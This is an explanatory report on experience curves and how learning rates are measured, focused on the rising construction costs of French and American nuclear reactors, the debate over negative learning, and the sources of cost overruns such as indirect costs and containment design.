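# When learning curves fail: rising and stalled costs in nuclear power, carbon capture and fusion

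## Experience curves and how they are measured

An experience curve, also called a learning curve or Wright's law, describes how the cost of one unit of a product changes by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. The percentage by which cost falls per doubling is the learning rate. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have followed such curves for decades, and forecasters use them to project a technology's cost after years of further growth.

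Nuclear reactors in the United States and France became more expensive as utilities built more of them, a pattern called negative learning. Carbon capture and storage (CCS), which separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust and stores it underground, looks more like stalled learning, because companies have completed projects but costs have not clearly fallen. Fusion power has no commercial plants, so it has no experience curve. Anyone projecting the cost of a new kind of power plant, AI chip or robot has to judge which of these records it will resemble, and that judgement depends on how analysts measured the records.

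### Wright's aircraft

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the founding paper, "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", in 1936. In 1922 he had begun studying how cost varied with quantity, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes how Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane, or one component of that cost, against the aeroplane's place in the production sequence. Cost fell steeply at first and then more slowly, and the curve became a straight line on logarithmic scales. Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

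*Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) illustrates the now-famous 20% rate with aircraft assembly, where the eighth plane took only 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth only 80% as much as the fiftieth. Wright found that material and overhead costs also fell as quantity rose. He assumed that the manufacturer made no major changes during the production run, but reactor builders have often made such changes.

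Wright tracked the average labour per aircraft over all the aircraft completed so far. J. R. Crawford, working with data from the Second World War, tracked the labour in each successive aircraft. Over a long run the two curves have the same slope but different heights. At a 20% learning rate, the latest aircraft needs about two-thirds of the running average labour, so a planner who confuses the two measures can badly misjudge the cost of the next unit.

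Others soon extended the claim beyond aircraft and labour. In 1968 Bruce Henderson of the Boston Consulting Group asserted that all costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output, without limit. In *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Thompson (2012) accepts that the link between cost and cumulative output is among the best-documented regularities in economics. But he doubts that organisations' learning explains it, because he finds too little direct evidence. Wright had also been careful not to call his result a learning curve.

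### The formula

In its usual form the experience curve is

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, and b is a constant that sets the steepness. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), however large x already is. The learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−b), and a 20% rate corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Some papers, among them *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), also quote the "progress ratio", 2^(−b), which is the share of cost that remains after a doubling. An "80% curve" and a 20% learning rate are the same thing. Taking logarithms gives log C(x) = log C₁ − b log x, so an analyst can estimate b by fitting a straight line to the logged data. Ninety years after Wright's paper the same formula appears in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for plants that nobody has yet built.

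Small differences in the learning rate compound with each doubling of cumulative production. Ten doublings increase cumulative production about a thousandfold. Over those ten doublings, a 20% learning rate reduces cost to 0.8^10, or about 11% of its starting level, while a 2% rate reduces it only to about 82%. A rate of minus 10%, which is negative learning, raises cost to 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its starting level.

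| Learning rate | Doublings needed to halve cost | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.7 | about 6-fold |
| 20% | 3.1 | about 9-fold |
| 8% | 8.3 | about 320-fold |
| 2% | 34 | about 21 billion-fold |

In practice, a technology with a 2% learning rate never halves its cost this way. Doublings also become harder to achieve as an industry matures, because each one requires as many new units as have already been built. A country that has built fifty reactors needs fifty more for its next doubling. *FTT:Power* (2012), a paper on a global power-sector model, points out that the same number of extra sales therefore lowers the cost of a new technology more than that of a mature one.

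The formula describes a pattern in data, and a given product may not fit it. Colasuonno relays Harold Asher's 1956 argument that the costs of a product and each of its parts can all follow straight lines on logarithmic scales only if every part has the same learning rate. Otherwise, the parts that get cheaper slowly make up a growing share of the total cost, and the curve flattens. If half of a product's initial cost falls by 20% per doubling and the other half stays constant, the first doubling cuts the total by 10%, but the tenth cuts it by only about 2.4%. A high learning rate measured early can therefore be a poor predictor of later cost reductions.

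### Published rates for solar, batteries and wind

Most long-run estimates of the learning rate for solar modules lie between 20% and 27%. Meissner and Burke, writing for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, give 20% for 1976–2019. Newer estimates, which include the sharp drop in module prices in 2023 and 2024, are higher. The International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, or ITRPV (2026), an annual industry survey, gives 26% for 1976–2025, and Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, give 26.7%.

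Earlier studies had reported learning rates for lithium-ion batteries from 14% to 30%, as Ziegler and Trancik found in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020). Simple projections from the price data behind those studies showed cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour as early as 2009 or as late as 2027. Ziegler and Trancik traced the numbers back to their original sources, converted them to common units and built a representative series. For 1992–2016 they estimated a learning rate of 20% for cells of all shapes and 24% for cylindrical cells, the oldest commercial type. Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%* uses their data and arrives at 18.9%, about a point below their estimate for all cells.

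Offshore wind has a lower learning rate than onshore wind. Meissner and Burke use offshore wind as a benchmark, with a learning rate of around 8%. At that rate, halving the cost takes more than eight doublings.

### Choices that change the answer

Almost all of these figures are rates for prices, not costs. Cost is what the maker spends, price is what the buyer pays, and the difference is the maker's margin, which can be negative. Analysts generally prefer cost data, but Ziegler and Trancik found that published battery figures were much more often prices. Using prices makes no difference to the learning rate if the margin stays a fixed share of the price, but margins change. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reported that pack prices fell by 8% in 2025 even though battery metals became more expensive. It attributed the fall to overcapacity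 and fierce competition as well as a shift to a cheaper chemistry, so some of the decline probably came out of manufacturers' profits. Prices can also understate learning when young companies sell their first units below cost, as Meissner and Burke say carbon-removal firms do.

Measured learning rates for the same product can differ widely depending on whether they track labour or price, as Boeing's B-17 bomber shows. In Mishina's data, direct labour per airframe fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. Over the production run of 6,847 aircraft, the price the government paid Boeing fell from $242,200 to $144,824, or roughly 4% per doubling, before any allowance for inflation or improvements to the aircraft. Materials made up most of a bomber's cost, and savings in labour did little to reduce the cost of materials.

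The measured cost of a power plant also depends on whether it includes interest during construction. Overnight cost leaves interest out, as if the plant were built all at once. Suppose two plants each have an overnight cost of $5 billion, spending is even over the construction period and interest is 7% a year. A plant that takes five years to build has cost about $5.9 billion by the day it opens, and one that takes ten years has cost about $7.1 billion. The slower plant costs 20% more with interest included, even though the overnight costs are the same. Overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders are getting more efficient at the work itself, but the figure with interest is closer to what the owner has to recover from customers.

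Long series also need a correction for inflation, and analysts do not agree on the index. ITRPV uses American consumer prices, while Ziegler and Trancik use the deflator for gross domestic product, a broader index of prices across the economy. If one index rises one percentage point a year faster than another, they differ by 28% after 25 years. The effect on the learning rate depends on how many times capacity doubles in that period. Installed lithium-ion capacity went from about 130 kilowatt-hours in 1991 to 78,000 megawatt-hours in 2016, by Our World in Data's figures, or some 19 doublings. Over that many doublings, a 28% discrepancy shifts the learning rate by about one point. Over only four doublings, it shifts the rate by about six points, enough to make flat costs look like negative learning. The choice of index therefore matters much more for slow-growing technologies such as nuclear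 power than for batteries.

Cumulative production is also hard to measure. Solar manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts of modules by the end of 2025, but ITRPV counts only 2,844 gigawatts as installed, since some modules were in warehouses or in transit and others had replaced older ones. The choice between world and national production usually matters more. If a country's costs halve while its own cumulative production doubles three times and the world's doubles six times, the learning rate is 21% on national production and 11% on world production. Which is right depends on whether know-how crosses borders. It plainly does for modules shipped in containers, but the case for using national production is stronger for plants that local crews assemble under local rules.

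The learning rate also depends on what counts as one unit. Batteries have become lighter and more compact as well as cheaper. When Ziegler and Trancik treated energy density as part of what the buyer gets, the estimated learning rate for all cell shapes rose from 20% to 27%.

The starting date can matter more than any of this. ITRPV's learning rate for solar is 26% from 1976 but 40.8% from 2006. The later series begins at the end of a silicon shortage, which had kept modules expensive, and runs into a period of overcapacity, which made them very cheap, so 40.8% is not a reliable measure of the underlying pace of improvement. Meissner and Burke note that between about 2001 and 2005, by contrast, solar costs rose with deployment. Very early data pose a different problem because, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the curve holds only for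 technologies already on the market, and costs may even rise before that point.

Ignoring experience gained before the data series begins also biases the learning rate downwards, because it counts the first recorded units as more doublings of experience than they were. The Stanford-B curve, an older variant of the formula, corrects for this by adding a constant to x to represent what a manufacturer had already learned from similar products.

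### Learning, scale and time

Even a carefully measured experience curve combines learning with other effects, such as economies of scale. Strictly defined, learning depends on how much a producer has made so far, while economies of scale depend on how much it makes per month or year. A large factory can spread its tooling over more units and divide the work more finely from the day it opens. Wright's explanations for falling costs included practised workers and spreading set-up time over more units, and Thompson considers only one of them unambiguously learning. The two effects are hard to separate because cumulative output and the rate of output usually rise together. B-17 production included a rare period when they did not. Boeing's deliveries of the production model grew from five aircraft in September 1941 to 362 in March 1944, and labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours to a low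 of 15,316 in August 1944. The factory then wound production down, and the aircraft delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each. Cumulative output was still growing, so on a pure experience curve the hours would have kept falling.

Costs can also fall over time because materials, machine tools and general engineering knowledge improve, whether or not a given factory is busy. If cost falls by 10% a year for such outside reasons, and cumulative production happens to double every two years, the data will show a 19% learning rate. As *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) recounts, Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that steady exponential growth in cumulative production and a steady exponential fall in cost always combine to give Wright's law. Battery prices fit several explanations at once. In Ziegler and Trancik's data, they fell by 13% a year, by 20%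 per doubling of the market and by 40% per doubling of patent filings. A close fit to cumulative production therefore cannot establish that building more batteries made them cheaper, although Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe that governments have often set policy as if it did.

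## Negative learning and the record of American and French reactors

Writers on nuclear power use the term "negative learning" for three different claims. The first is only that reactors became more expensive while builders were gaining experience. The second is that the experience drove costs up, so any country that builds many reactors should expect the same. The third is that costs rose for some other reason, such as a change of design, but builders kept learning and this limited the increase.

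Anyone deciding whether to build more reactors needs to know whether experience itself or new designs raise costs. If experience does, a larger programme will raise them further, but if new designs do, a utility can stick with the old design. An analyst can't tell the two apart from total costs alone. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of any given design by 10%, but over five doublings a utility moves to designs that are three times as expensive to build. Learning alone would reduce cost to 59% of its starting level, but with the new designs it rises to 177%. An experience curve fitted to the totals then gives a learning rate of about minus 12%.

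France is a good test of these claims because its nuclear programme had almost everything that should help builders learn. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility, built 58 pressurised water reactors between 1971 and the end of the century. It managed construction itself, ordered reactors in bulk, and based all but the last four on designs licensed from the American company Westinghouse. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF for much of that time, recalled telling engineers with good ideas to save them for the next series and change nothing in the current one. If costs rose even under these conditions, industry fragmentation cannot fully explain the increase.

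### How Grubler reconstructed French costs

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called the French programme "a case of negative learning by doing", meaning that cost per kilowatt rose as experience accumulated. Grubler (2009) set out his method in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*. There he explains that reliable French figures did not become public until 2000, when an inquiry commissioned by the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, released EDF's yearly spending on reactor construction. Grubler combined these figures with a 1999 parliamentary report. Neither source gave the cost of any single reactor, so he had to infer it.

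Grubler first took the start and completion dates of every reactor from the International Atomic Energy Agency's database. He then assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and tails off, and compared this pattern with actual spending at two French sites. He used it to estimate how much capacity EDF had in effect built each year. If EDF spent a fifth of the budget for each of three 900-megawatt reactors in one year, for example, it had in effect built 540 megawatts. He divided the year's spending by that capacity to get an average cost per kilowatt. He repeated the calculation with two sets of spending data, three definitions of completion and four spending patterns, for a total of 24 versions.

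Grubler's best estimate of the cost of French reactors, in 1998 francs, rises from about 4,200 per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. For the final series, the N4, it is 14,500, or 3.4 times the cost of the early reactors. Across all 24 versions of the estimate, costs rise by a factor of between 3 and 4.2. Grubler concluded that costs had risen substantially even in the most successful nuclear expansion in an industrialised country.

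The method is weakest for the last reactors. Grubler estimates that EDF carried out only 0.1–0.2 gigawatts of construction a year after 1990, so assigning a modest amount of spending to the wrong year or purpose could change the cost per kilowatt a great deal. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012) gives estimates for individual reactors and a smaller overall increase. Costs rise 2.5-fold before the N4 series and nearly threefold with it, excluding Civaux 2, one of the four N4 reactors. The best estimate for Civaux 2 is 20,200 francs per kilowatt, with an uncertainty range of 10,100 to 20,900.

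### The Court of Auditors' figures

In 2012 the Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office, published construction costs for each pair of reactors in the French fleet. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, compared these with Grubler's estimates and found that his were about right for the early reactors and too high for the later ones. By their calculation, cost per megawatt rose only 1.5-fold from the first reactors to the last.

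The figure of 1.5 compares Fessenheim, completed in 1978 at €836 per kilowatt in 2010 money, with Civaux, completed in 2002 at €1,251. It would be almost 2 if the comparison used the other N4 site, Chooz, which cost €1,635. Averages for each series are less sensitive to single sites, and the table shows them relative to the average for the first series, CP0, which is set to 1.

| Series | Reactors | Typical size (MW) | Average construction time (months) | Cost, Grubler (2012) | Cost, Court of Auditors |
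|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450–1,500 | 126 | 2.24–2.71 | 1.65 |

The two sources agree to within about 10% on the first 42 reactors. They differ on the last 16, and much of the difference comes from how they measure cost. Grubler's spending totals include interest during construction, whereas the Court's figures are overnight costs, which exclude it. The N4 reactors took twice as long to build as the CP0 reactors and so accumulated more interest. At 7% a year with even spending, interest adds about 20% to the cost of a plant that takes 63 months to build and about 46% to one that takes 126. Adding this interest to the Court's figures would raise the N4 ratio from 1.65 to about 2.0.

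The Court's accounting may explain some of the remaining difference. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object that the Court left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, and so arrived at €73 billion for the fleet instead of €83 billion. The omission lowers the level of French costs, but it affects the trend only if some reactors accounted for a disproportionate share of the missing money. If the money were spread in proportion to each reactor's cost, nothing in the table would change. The N4 reactors make up less than a tenth of the fleet's capacity. If they accounted for a third of the missing money, and the other reactors shared the rest in proportion to their capacity, N4's overnight cost would be about twice CP0's.

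French costs therefore rose while EDF was gaining experience. They rose by about two-thirds on the Court's overnight figures and about doubled with interest included. Grubler's original factor of 3.4 is probably too high, but both his figures and the Court's contradict the expectation that a large standardised programme would bring costs down.

### Learning within a design

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also looked for learning that the overall rise in costs might hide. They tried to explain the cost of each of the 29 pairs of reactors by its capacity, its construction time, two measures of its safety performance and three measures of experience: how many reactors EDF had already completed in total, how many of the same size, and how many of the same type.

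EDF's reactors became larger, slower to build and more numerous at the same time. Capacity and total experience had a correlation of 0.87, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects, and none of its estimates differed reliably from zero. The two economists instead used principal component regression, which merges variables that move together into a few blends and estimates the effect of each blend. With two blends, they found that cost rose about 1.2% with each earlier reactor of any kind, but fell 0.5% with each earlier reactor of the same size and 0.6% with each earlier reactor of the same type.

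They read the negative figures as evidence of learning within a standard design. In the abstract of the published version, *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (2015), they credit standardisation with "significant cost reductions". The estimates support a weaker claim, because one more reactor of an existing type adds one to all three counts, for a net effect of 1.2 minus 0.5 minus 0.6, or an increase of 0.1%. On these numbers, EDF held costs about level when it repeated a design and paid more when it introduced a new one. The estimate for reactors of the same type is also not really a separate measurement, because two blends determine the effects of all seven variables.

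EDF built a second pair of the same type at nine sites. According to the Court's raw figures, the second pair was cheaper than the first at five of them and more expensive at four. There is better evidence that costs fell after the first pair of a type, at least among the larger reactors. The first P4 pair, at Paluel, cost €1,531 per kilowatt and the other three averaged €1,191, a fall of 22%. The fall was 12% for the P'4 series and 23% for the N4, which was built at only two sites. The smaller CP0 reactors became slightly more expensive from pair to pair, and the CP1 series shows no clear trend. EDF probably did save money after building the first of a complicated new design, but the data are thin.

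Grubler (2009) raises the possibility, under the name "forgetting by doing", that experience itself increased costs. He refers to an older idea, the Bupp-Derian-Komanoff-Taylor hypothesis, that wider use of a technology inevitably makes it more complex. As more reactors operate, engineers discover problems and regulators add requirements, so the next plant costs more. This could happen even if builders' skills did not decline, because they may learn that their earlier plants lacked things a reactor needs.

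Yet Grubler's own history of the French programme mostly describes decisions that EDF and the government could have made differently. EDF wanted larger reactors, equipment makers wanted more French components, and the atomic energy commission wanted a French design. EDF also stretched out construction after 1981 because it had ordered more capacity than the country needed. Grubler thinks safety improvements played only a small part. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque partly disagree, because they found that reactors with better safety records had cost more. Neither result shows that accumulated experience forced the changes. The French evidence best fits the view that new designs and longer schedules raised costs while some learning continued within each design.

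### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

American costs rose much further than French costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted 104 American reactors, the last of which had an overnight cost per megawatt seven times that of the first. Over 6.7 doublings, that increase is equivalent to a learning rate of about minus 34%. American costs also rose faster, by 10–15% a year after inflation while French costs were rising by about 5%, according to Grubler's 2009 report.

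Before the increase, costs appeared to fall, first across the demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s and again across the "turnkey" plants of 1964–1967, which manufacturers sold to utilities at a fixed price. These early figures are hard to interpret because many demonstration reactors had a capacity of only tens of megawatts, and manufacturers never published what the turnkey plants had cost them. The manufacturers probably lost more than $1 billion on the deals, so the low prices don't show that costs were low. When manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices, utilities had to bear the overruns. In 2002 dollars, overnight cost rose from about $1,500 per kilowatt for reactors begun in the 1960s to about $4,000 for those begun in the early to mid-1970s.

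A popular explanation for the increase is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 and the regulation that followed. The comparison by starting date cannot test this explanation, because many reactors begun in the 1970s were still unfinished in 1979. Other evidence suggests that the industry was already in trouble. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey and Hultman add in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …?* that costs were already rising rapidly and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

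Cancellations are only indirect evidence about costs, though. Growth in electricity demand had slowed from about 7% a year to about 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and utilities had too many power stations. They normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but in 1975 they had 35% more. A utility in that position would cancel a reactor even if its expected cost had not changed.

The accident did affect plants then under construction. Koomey and Hultman show that the shortest construction times stayed at around five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, rose for those begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then fell. They suggest that the 1973 and 1974 plants were just far enough along in 1979 for new safety rules to require extensive changes, while later plants were easier to modify. But interest rates also peaked in this period, at around 20%, and utilities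 with spare capacity had little reason to hurry. Not every plant under construction at the time of the accident became a financial disaster. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

Three Mile Island also shows how operating experience could raise costs. Regulators learned from the accident that existing plants were less safe than they had believed, and some of the later cost increase arguably came from acting on that knowledge. How much is unclear, and French costs rose without a comparable accident in France.

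American data are less useful for detecting learning within a design, because utilities seldom built the same plant twice. Several studies from the 1980s and 1990s, reviewed by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, instead compared builders with different amounts of experience. They found significant learning only where the utility managed construction itself. One explanation is that experienced outside contractors became more efficient but kept the savings by charging more. Another is that they had little incentive to economise, because they worked under cost-plus contracts, which reimburse whatever the contractor spends and pay a fee on top. Either way, some American builders were learning even as the average reactor became more expensive.

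### The dispute over seven countries

The case for negative learning rested largely on the United States and France until 2016, when Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for 349 reactors, 58% of all those ever built. The reactors were in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose less sharply in other countries and fell continuously in South Korea, according to the summary. The three concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

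Nordhaus made the argument more forcefully in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. He thought it was extraordinary to claim that people get worse at a task the more they do it, and he attributed cost trends to policies, institutions and engineering cultures. His data could count against the claim that experience itself raises costs even if costs had risen in most countries, because one well-documented exception is enough to show that an increase is not inevitable.

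Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied that the data did not support the conclusion. They wrote that from the 1970s on, South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where overnight costs appeared to fall. Lovering largely agreed about the other countries. In an interview with Reimers (2016), *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, she defended her team against the charge of picking favourable countries by noting that the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan all showed rising costs. Nordhaus had earlier listed Japan among the countries with stable or declining costs. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) cites the paper by Lovering and her colleagues among its evidence that negative learning occurred in six countries, which is fair if negative learning means only that costs rose.

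South Korea is thus the main evidence that reactor costs can fall. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reported that costs there had fallen by 50% since the first reactor in 1971. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note that the figures came privately from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody could check them independently. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus also gave the number of Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28, which suggests that some of the costs may have been estimates for unfinished plants. These are good reasons for caution about the size of the decline, but they do not show that costs rose. The Korean programme needs to be examined separately, as does China's.

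The two sides also disagreed about which years to count. Lovering and her colleagues included the early American reactors, whose falling costs earlier studies had left out. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler answered that the costs of small demonstration plants are a poor guide to the cost of building 1,000-megawatt reactors after 1970. They are right about forecasting the cost of a modern plant, but leaving out the early years makes the increase look like a permanent feature of the technology. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) covers seven countries and the same 58% share of reactors. It finds that rapidly falling costs gave way to rapidly rising ones in the late 1960s and 1970s, a reversal that a single learning rate cannot describe.

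Both sets of critics objected that overnight cost leaves out interest. Gilbert and colleagues cite the original paper's estimate that interest averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. They argue that long construction times are part of the technology, and that a buyer has to pay for them. Lovering told Reimers that financing conditions differ so much between countries and decades that they would obscure the trend in construction costs, an argument she repeated with Nordhaus and Yip in *Apples and oranges* (2017). She also told Reimers that American overnight costs rose even after correcting for longer construction times.

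Both sides have a point, since the critics were asking what a reactor costs its owner and Lovering was asking whether builders became more efficient. Including interest would generally have made the cost increases steeper, because construction times lengthened in most programmes, but it would not have shown whether the increases were inherent.

Gilbert and colleagues also objected that more than 97% of a sample of 180 reactors had exceeded their budgets, with a median overrun of 65%. This objection concerns financial risk more than learning, because an overrun compares a plant's final cost with its own estimate, whereas a learning rate compares successive plants. If every reactor in a series has the same budget and overruns it by 65%, costs are flat, so learning has stalled but is not negative. *Four Ways to Scale Up* blurs this distinction when it describes delays and overruns at the Vogtle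 and V.C. Summer plants, the first new American projects after Three Mile Island, as negative learning. Companies there were building an unfamiliar design after decades without orders, and had lost much of the experience their predecessors had gained.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus wrote that nuclear power has no single or intrinsic learning rate. Despite the hostility of the exchange, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler agreed, writing that at best each country has its own trend. This is hard to reconcile with Grubler's 2009 statement that every country with a significant programme had "invariably" shown negative learning. Rising costs in several countries do not establish a law, as Lovering and her colleagues argued, but their critics were right that this record is a poor basis for promising that the next reactors will be cheap.

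### Why one source gives 2% and another a negative rate

Published learning rates for nuclear fission still differ widely. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion costs, reports historical rates of 2% to 15% depending on the country and reactor design, and notes that Grubler and others have found negative rates. These figures may not measure the same thing, so 2% is not necessarily the cautious choice.

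They can both be correct, because a fixed design can have a small positive learning rate while the programme as a whole has a strongly negative one. *Too cheap to meter?* defines the learning rate by comparing a first-of-a-kind plant with later copies of it. Grubler followed an entire national programme through several changes of design. The Court of Auditors' figures yield both kinds of result. They imply a learning rate of about minus 13% over the four doublings from the middle of CP0, the first series, to the middle of N4, the last. Grubler's estimates for the same series give minus 22% to minus 28%. Within individual series, comparing the first and last pairs gives rates from about minus 5% for CP0 to plus 23% for N4. These are rough calculations from very few plants.

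Differences in starting date and cost measure widen the range of estimated learning rates further. An American series that begins with the demonstration reactors includes years of falling costs, while one that begins around 1970 shows almost only increases. Koomey and Hultman's *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007), which covers 99 reactors, uses the later starting date. Including interest in the cost makes learning rates more negative wherever construction slowed.

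Over five doublings of reactor capacity, a learning rate of 2% implies that costs will fall by about 10%, while a rate of minus 13% implies that they will rise by about 84%. The forecast of falling costs makes sense only if utilities will keep building the same design under stable rules. EDF did this for several years at a time, but American utilities hardly did it at all.

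## What made reactors dearer: design, regulation and work on site

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, attribute 72% of the increase in the cost of American reactors between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings, rather than to the plant itself. The reactor they followed, a Westinghouse model with four cooling loops, kept the same basic design throughout.

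Eash-Gates and colleagues first checked whether a mixture of designs was hiding some learning. An experience curve fitted to 107 American plants gave a learning rate of minus 115%, meaning that cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Comparing only the first and last reactors gives a much milder minus 34%, probably because three-quarters of the capacity was built in the last two doublings, when costs were rising fastest. They next looked at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed, the point after which costs should fall by 6% per doubling according to one industry guideline. Costs rose for all four designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

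EDF at least held costs about level when it repeated a design, but in the United States, using the same reactor model standardised plants only weakly. Their buildings, pipework, sites and builders could still differ, and rules changed between one plant and the next.

### Where the money went

The cost figures come from a database that the engineering firm United Engineers & Constructors kept for the U.S. Department of Energy. It described a standard plant on an imaginary site, and the firm revised it regularly to reflect builders' experience. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the plant's cost into 61 accounts and calculated each account's share of the total increase. Very few accounts fell. The largest increases in indirect costs were in engineering done at head office, supervision on site, temporary facilities, and payroll insurance and taxes.

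They also estimated how much each part of the plant had contributed to these indirect costs, by assigning each component a share in proportion to its labour, materials, equipment and safety-related content. By this estimate, the biggest contributors were the system that makes the steam, the turbine generator and the containment building. The method assumes that indirect costs follow these proportions, so it would not reveal a component that caused unusual trouble on site.

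In an earlier edition of the same database, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Phase VI Update (1983) Report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program* (1984), the cost of a typical large reactor rises from $964 million in 1978 to $2,016 million in 1983, after inflation. Direct costs rose by 8% a year and indirect costs by 29%. The cost of a large coal plant rose from $538 million to $663 million over the same period, mostly because of equipment to clean its exhaust gases. Hours of field supervision grew by 50% a year at the reactor and 7% at the coal plant.

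Some of the increase in the reactor's estimated cost may come from estimators correcting figures that had been too low. Even so, estimates for large power stations in general did not rise in the same way over those five years.

### How one change spreads through a project

Suppose a new rule requires stronger supports for a pipe that a crew has already installed. Engineers recalculate the loads and issue new drawings, and a supplier makes new parts. The crew replaces the supports while electricians due in the same room wait or go elsewhere. Inspectors check the work again and file new records. The owner keeps paying for supervisors, cranes and site offices throughout, and interest accumulates on the money spent so far. The delay also gives regulators more time to change another rule before the plant opens.

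Design errors can raise costs just as regulations can. In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a supplier who finds an error in a component drawing. The owner then pays the designer to revise the drawing, the supplier for lost factory time, the site crews for waiting, and the lenders for the extra months.

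They estimated these effects by comparing two versions of a 1,144-megawatt plant from the same database. The well-run version cost $1.46 billion in 1987 dollars, before interest, and took 72 months. The typical version cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. In their model, rework increases the amount of work by about 33%, and crews get 75% as much done per hour, so site labour rises by a factor of 1.33 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.77. The model assumes that 30% of construction time grows in proportion to labour, so the schedule stretches by a factor of 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.77, or 1.23, to about 89 months. Late equipment adds the remaining nine months.

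With interest at 4% a year, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more than the well-run one. Forsyth and colleagues attribute 48% of the difference to rework, 30% to low productivity, 18% to interest and 4% to late equipment. They chose the inputs to make the parts add up to the known gap, so these shares illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it. Interest would have added more at 1980s rates. According to government figures cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from 35% for those begun a decade earlier.

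Contracts can add to the cost. A company working for a fixed price loses money when someone else's error delays it, which gives it a reason to sue. In the model, construction subcontractors lose about $61 million to such delays. At Vogtle in Georgia, contractors billed the owners an extra $58 million for excavation, claiming that the owners had given them poor information about the site, and went to court when the owners paid only half. Cost-plus contracts avoid most of these disputes, but under them only the owner has a reason to save money.

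### The containment building

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined one structure more closely, the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. They could take its dimensions from published drawings and extend the comparison to 2017. For each material, they calculated direct cost per watt as

cost = (V ÷ Q) × (f × p + w ÷ v)

where V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's output, f the share of the volume that the material fills, p its price, w the hourly wage and v the volume that one worker installs in an hour. If v halves, labour cost doubles. When several factors change at once, the method divides the increase between them according to the logarithm of each change. If wages double while v halves, for instance, labour cost quadruples and each factor gets half of the blame.

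The containment building's direct cost more than doubled in real terms between 1976 and 2017, and about 80% of the increase came after 1987. Between 1976 and 1987 the building's dimensions did not change, and its cost rose mainly because steelworkers installed 40% less per hour and concrete workers 50% less. After 1987 the main cause was a new design, Westinghouse's AP1000. Its emergency cooling relies on air flowing naturally between the steel shell and the concrete, so the two layers had to stand separately instead of supporting each other. The steel became five times as thick. Cheaper steel and faster installation of the shell offset only part of the increase.

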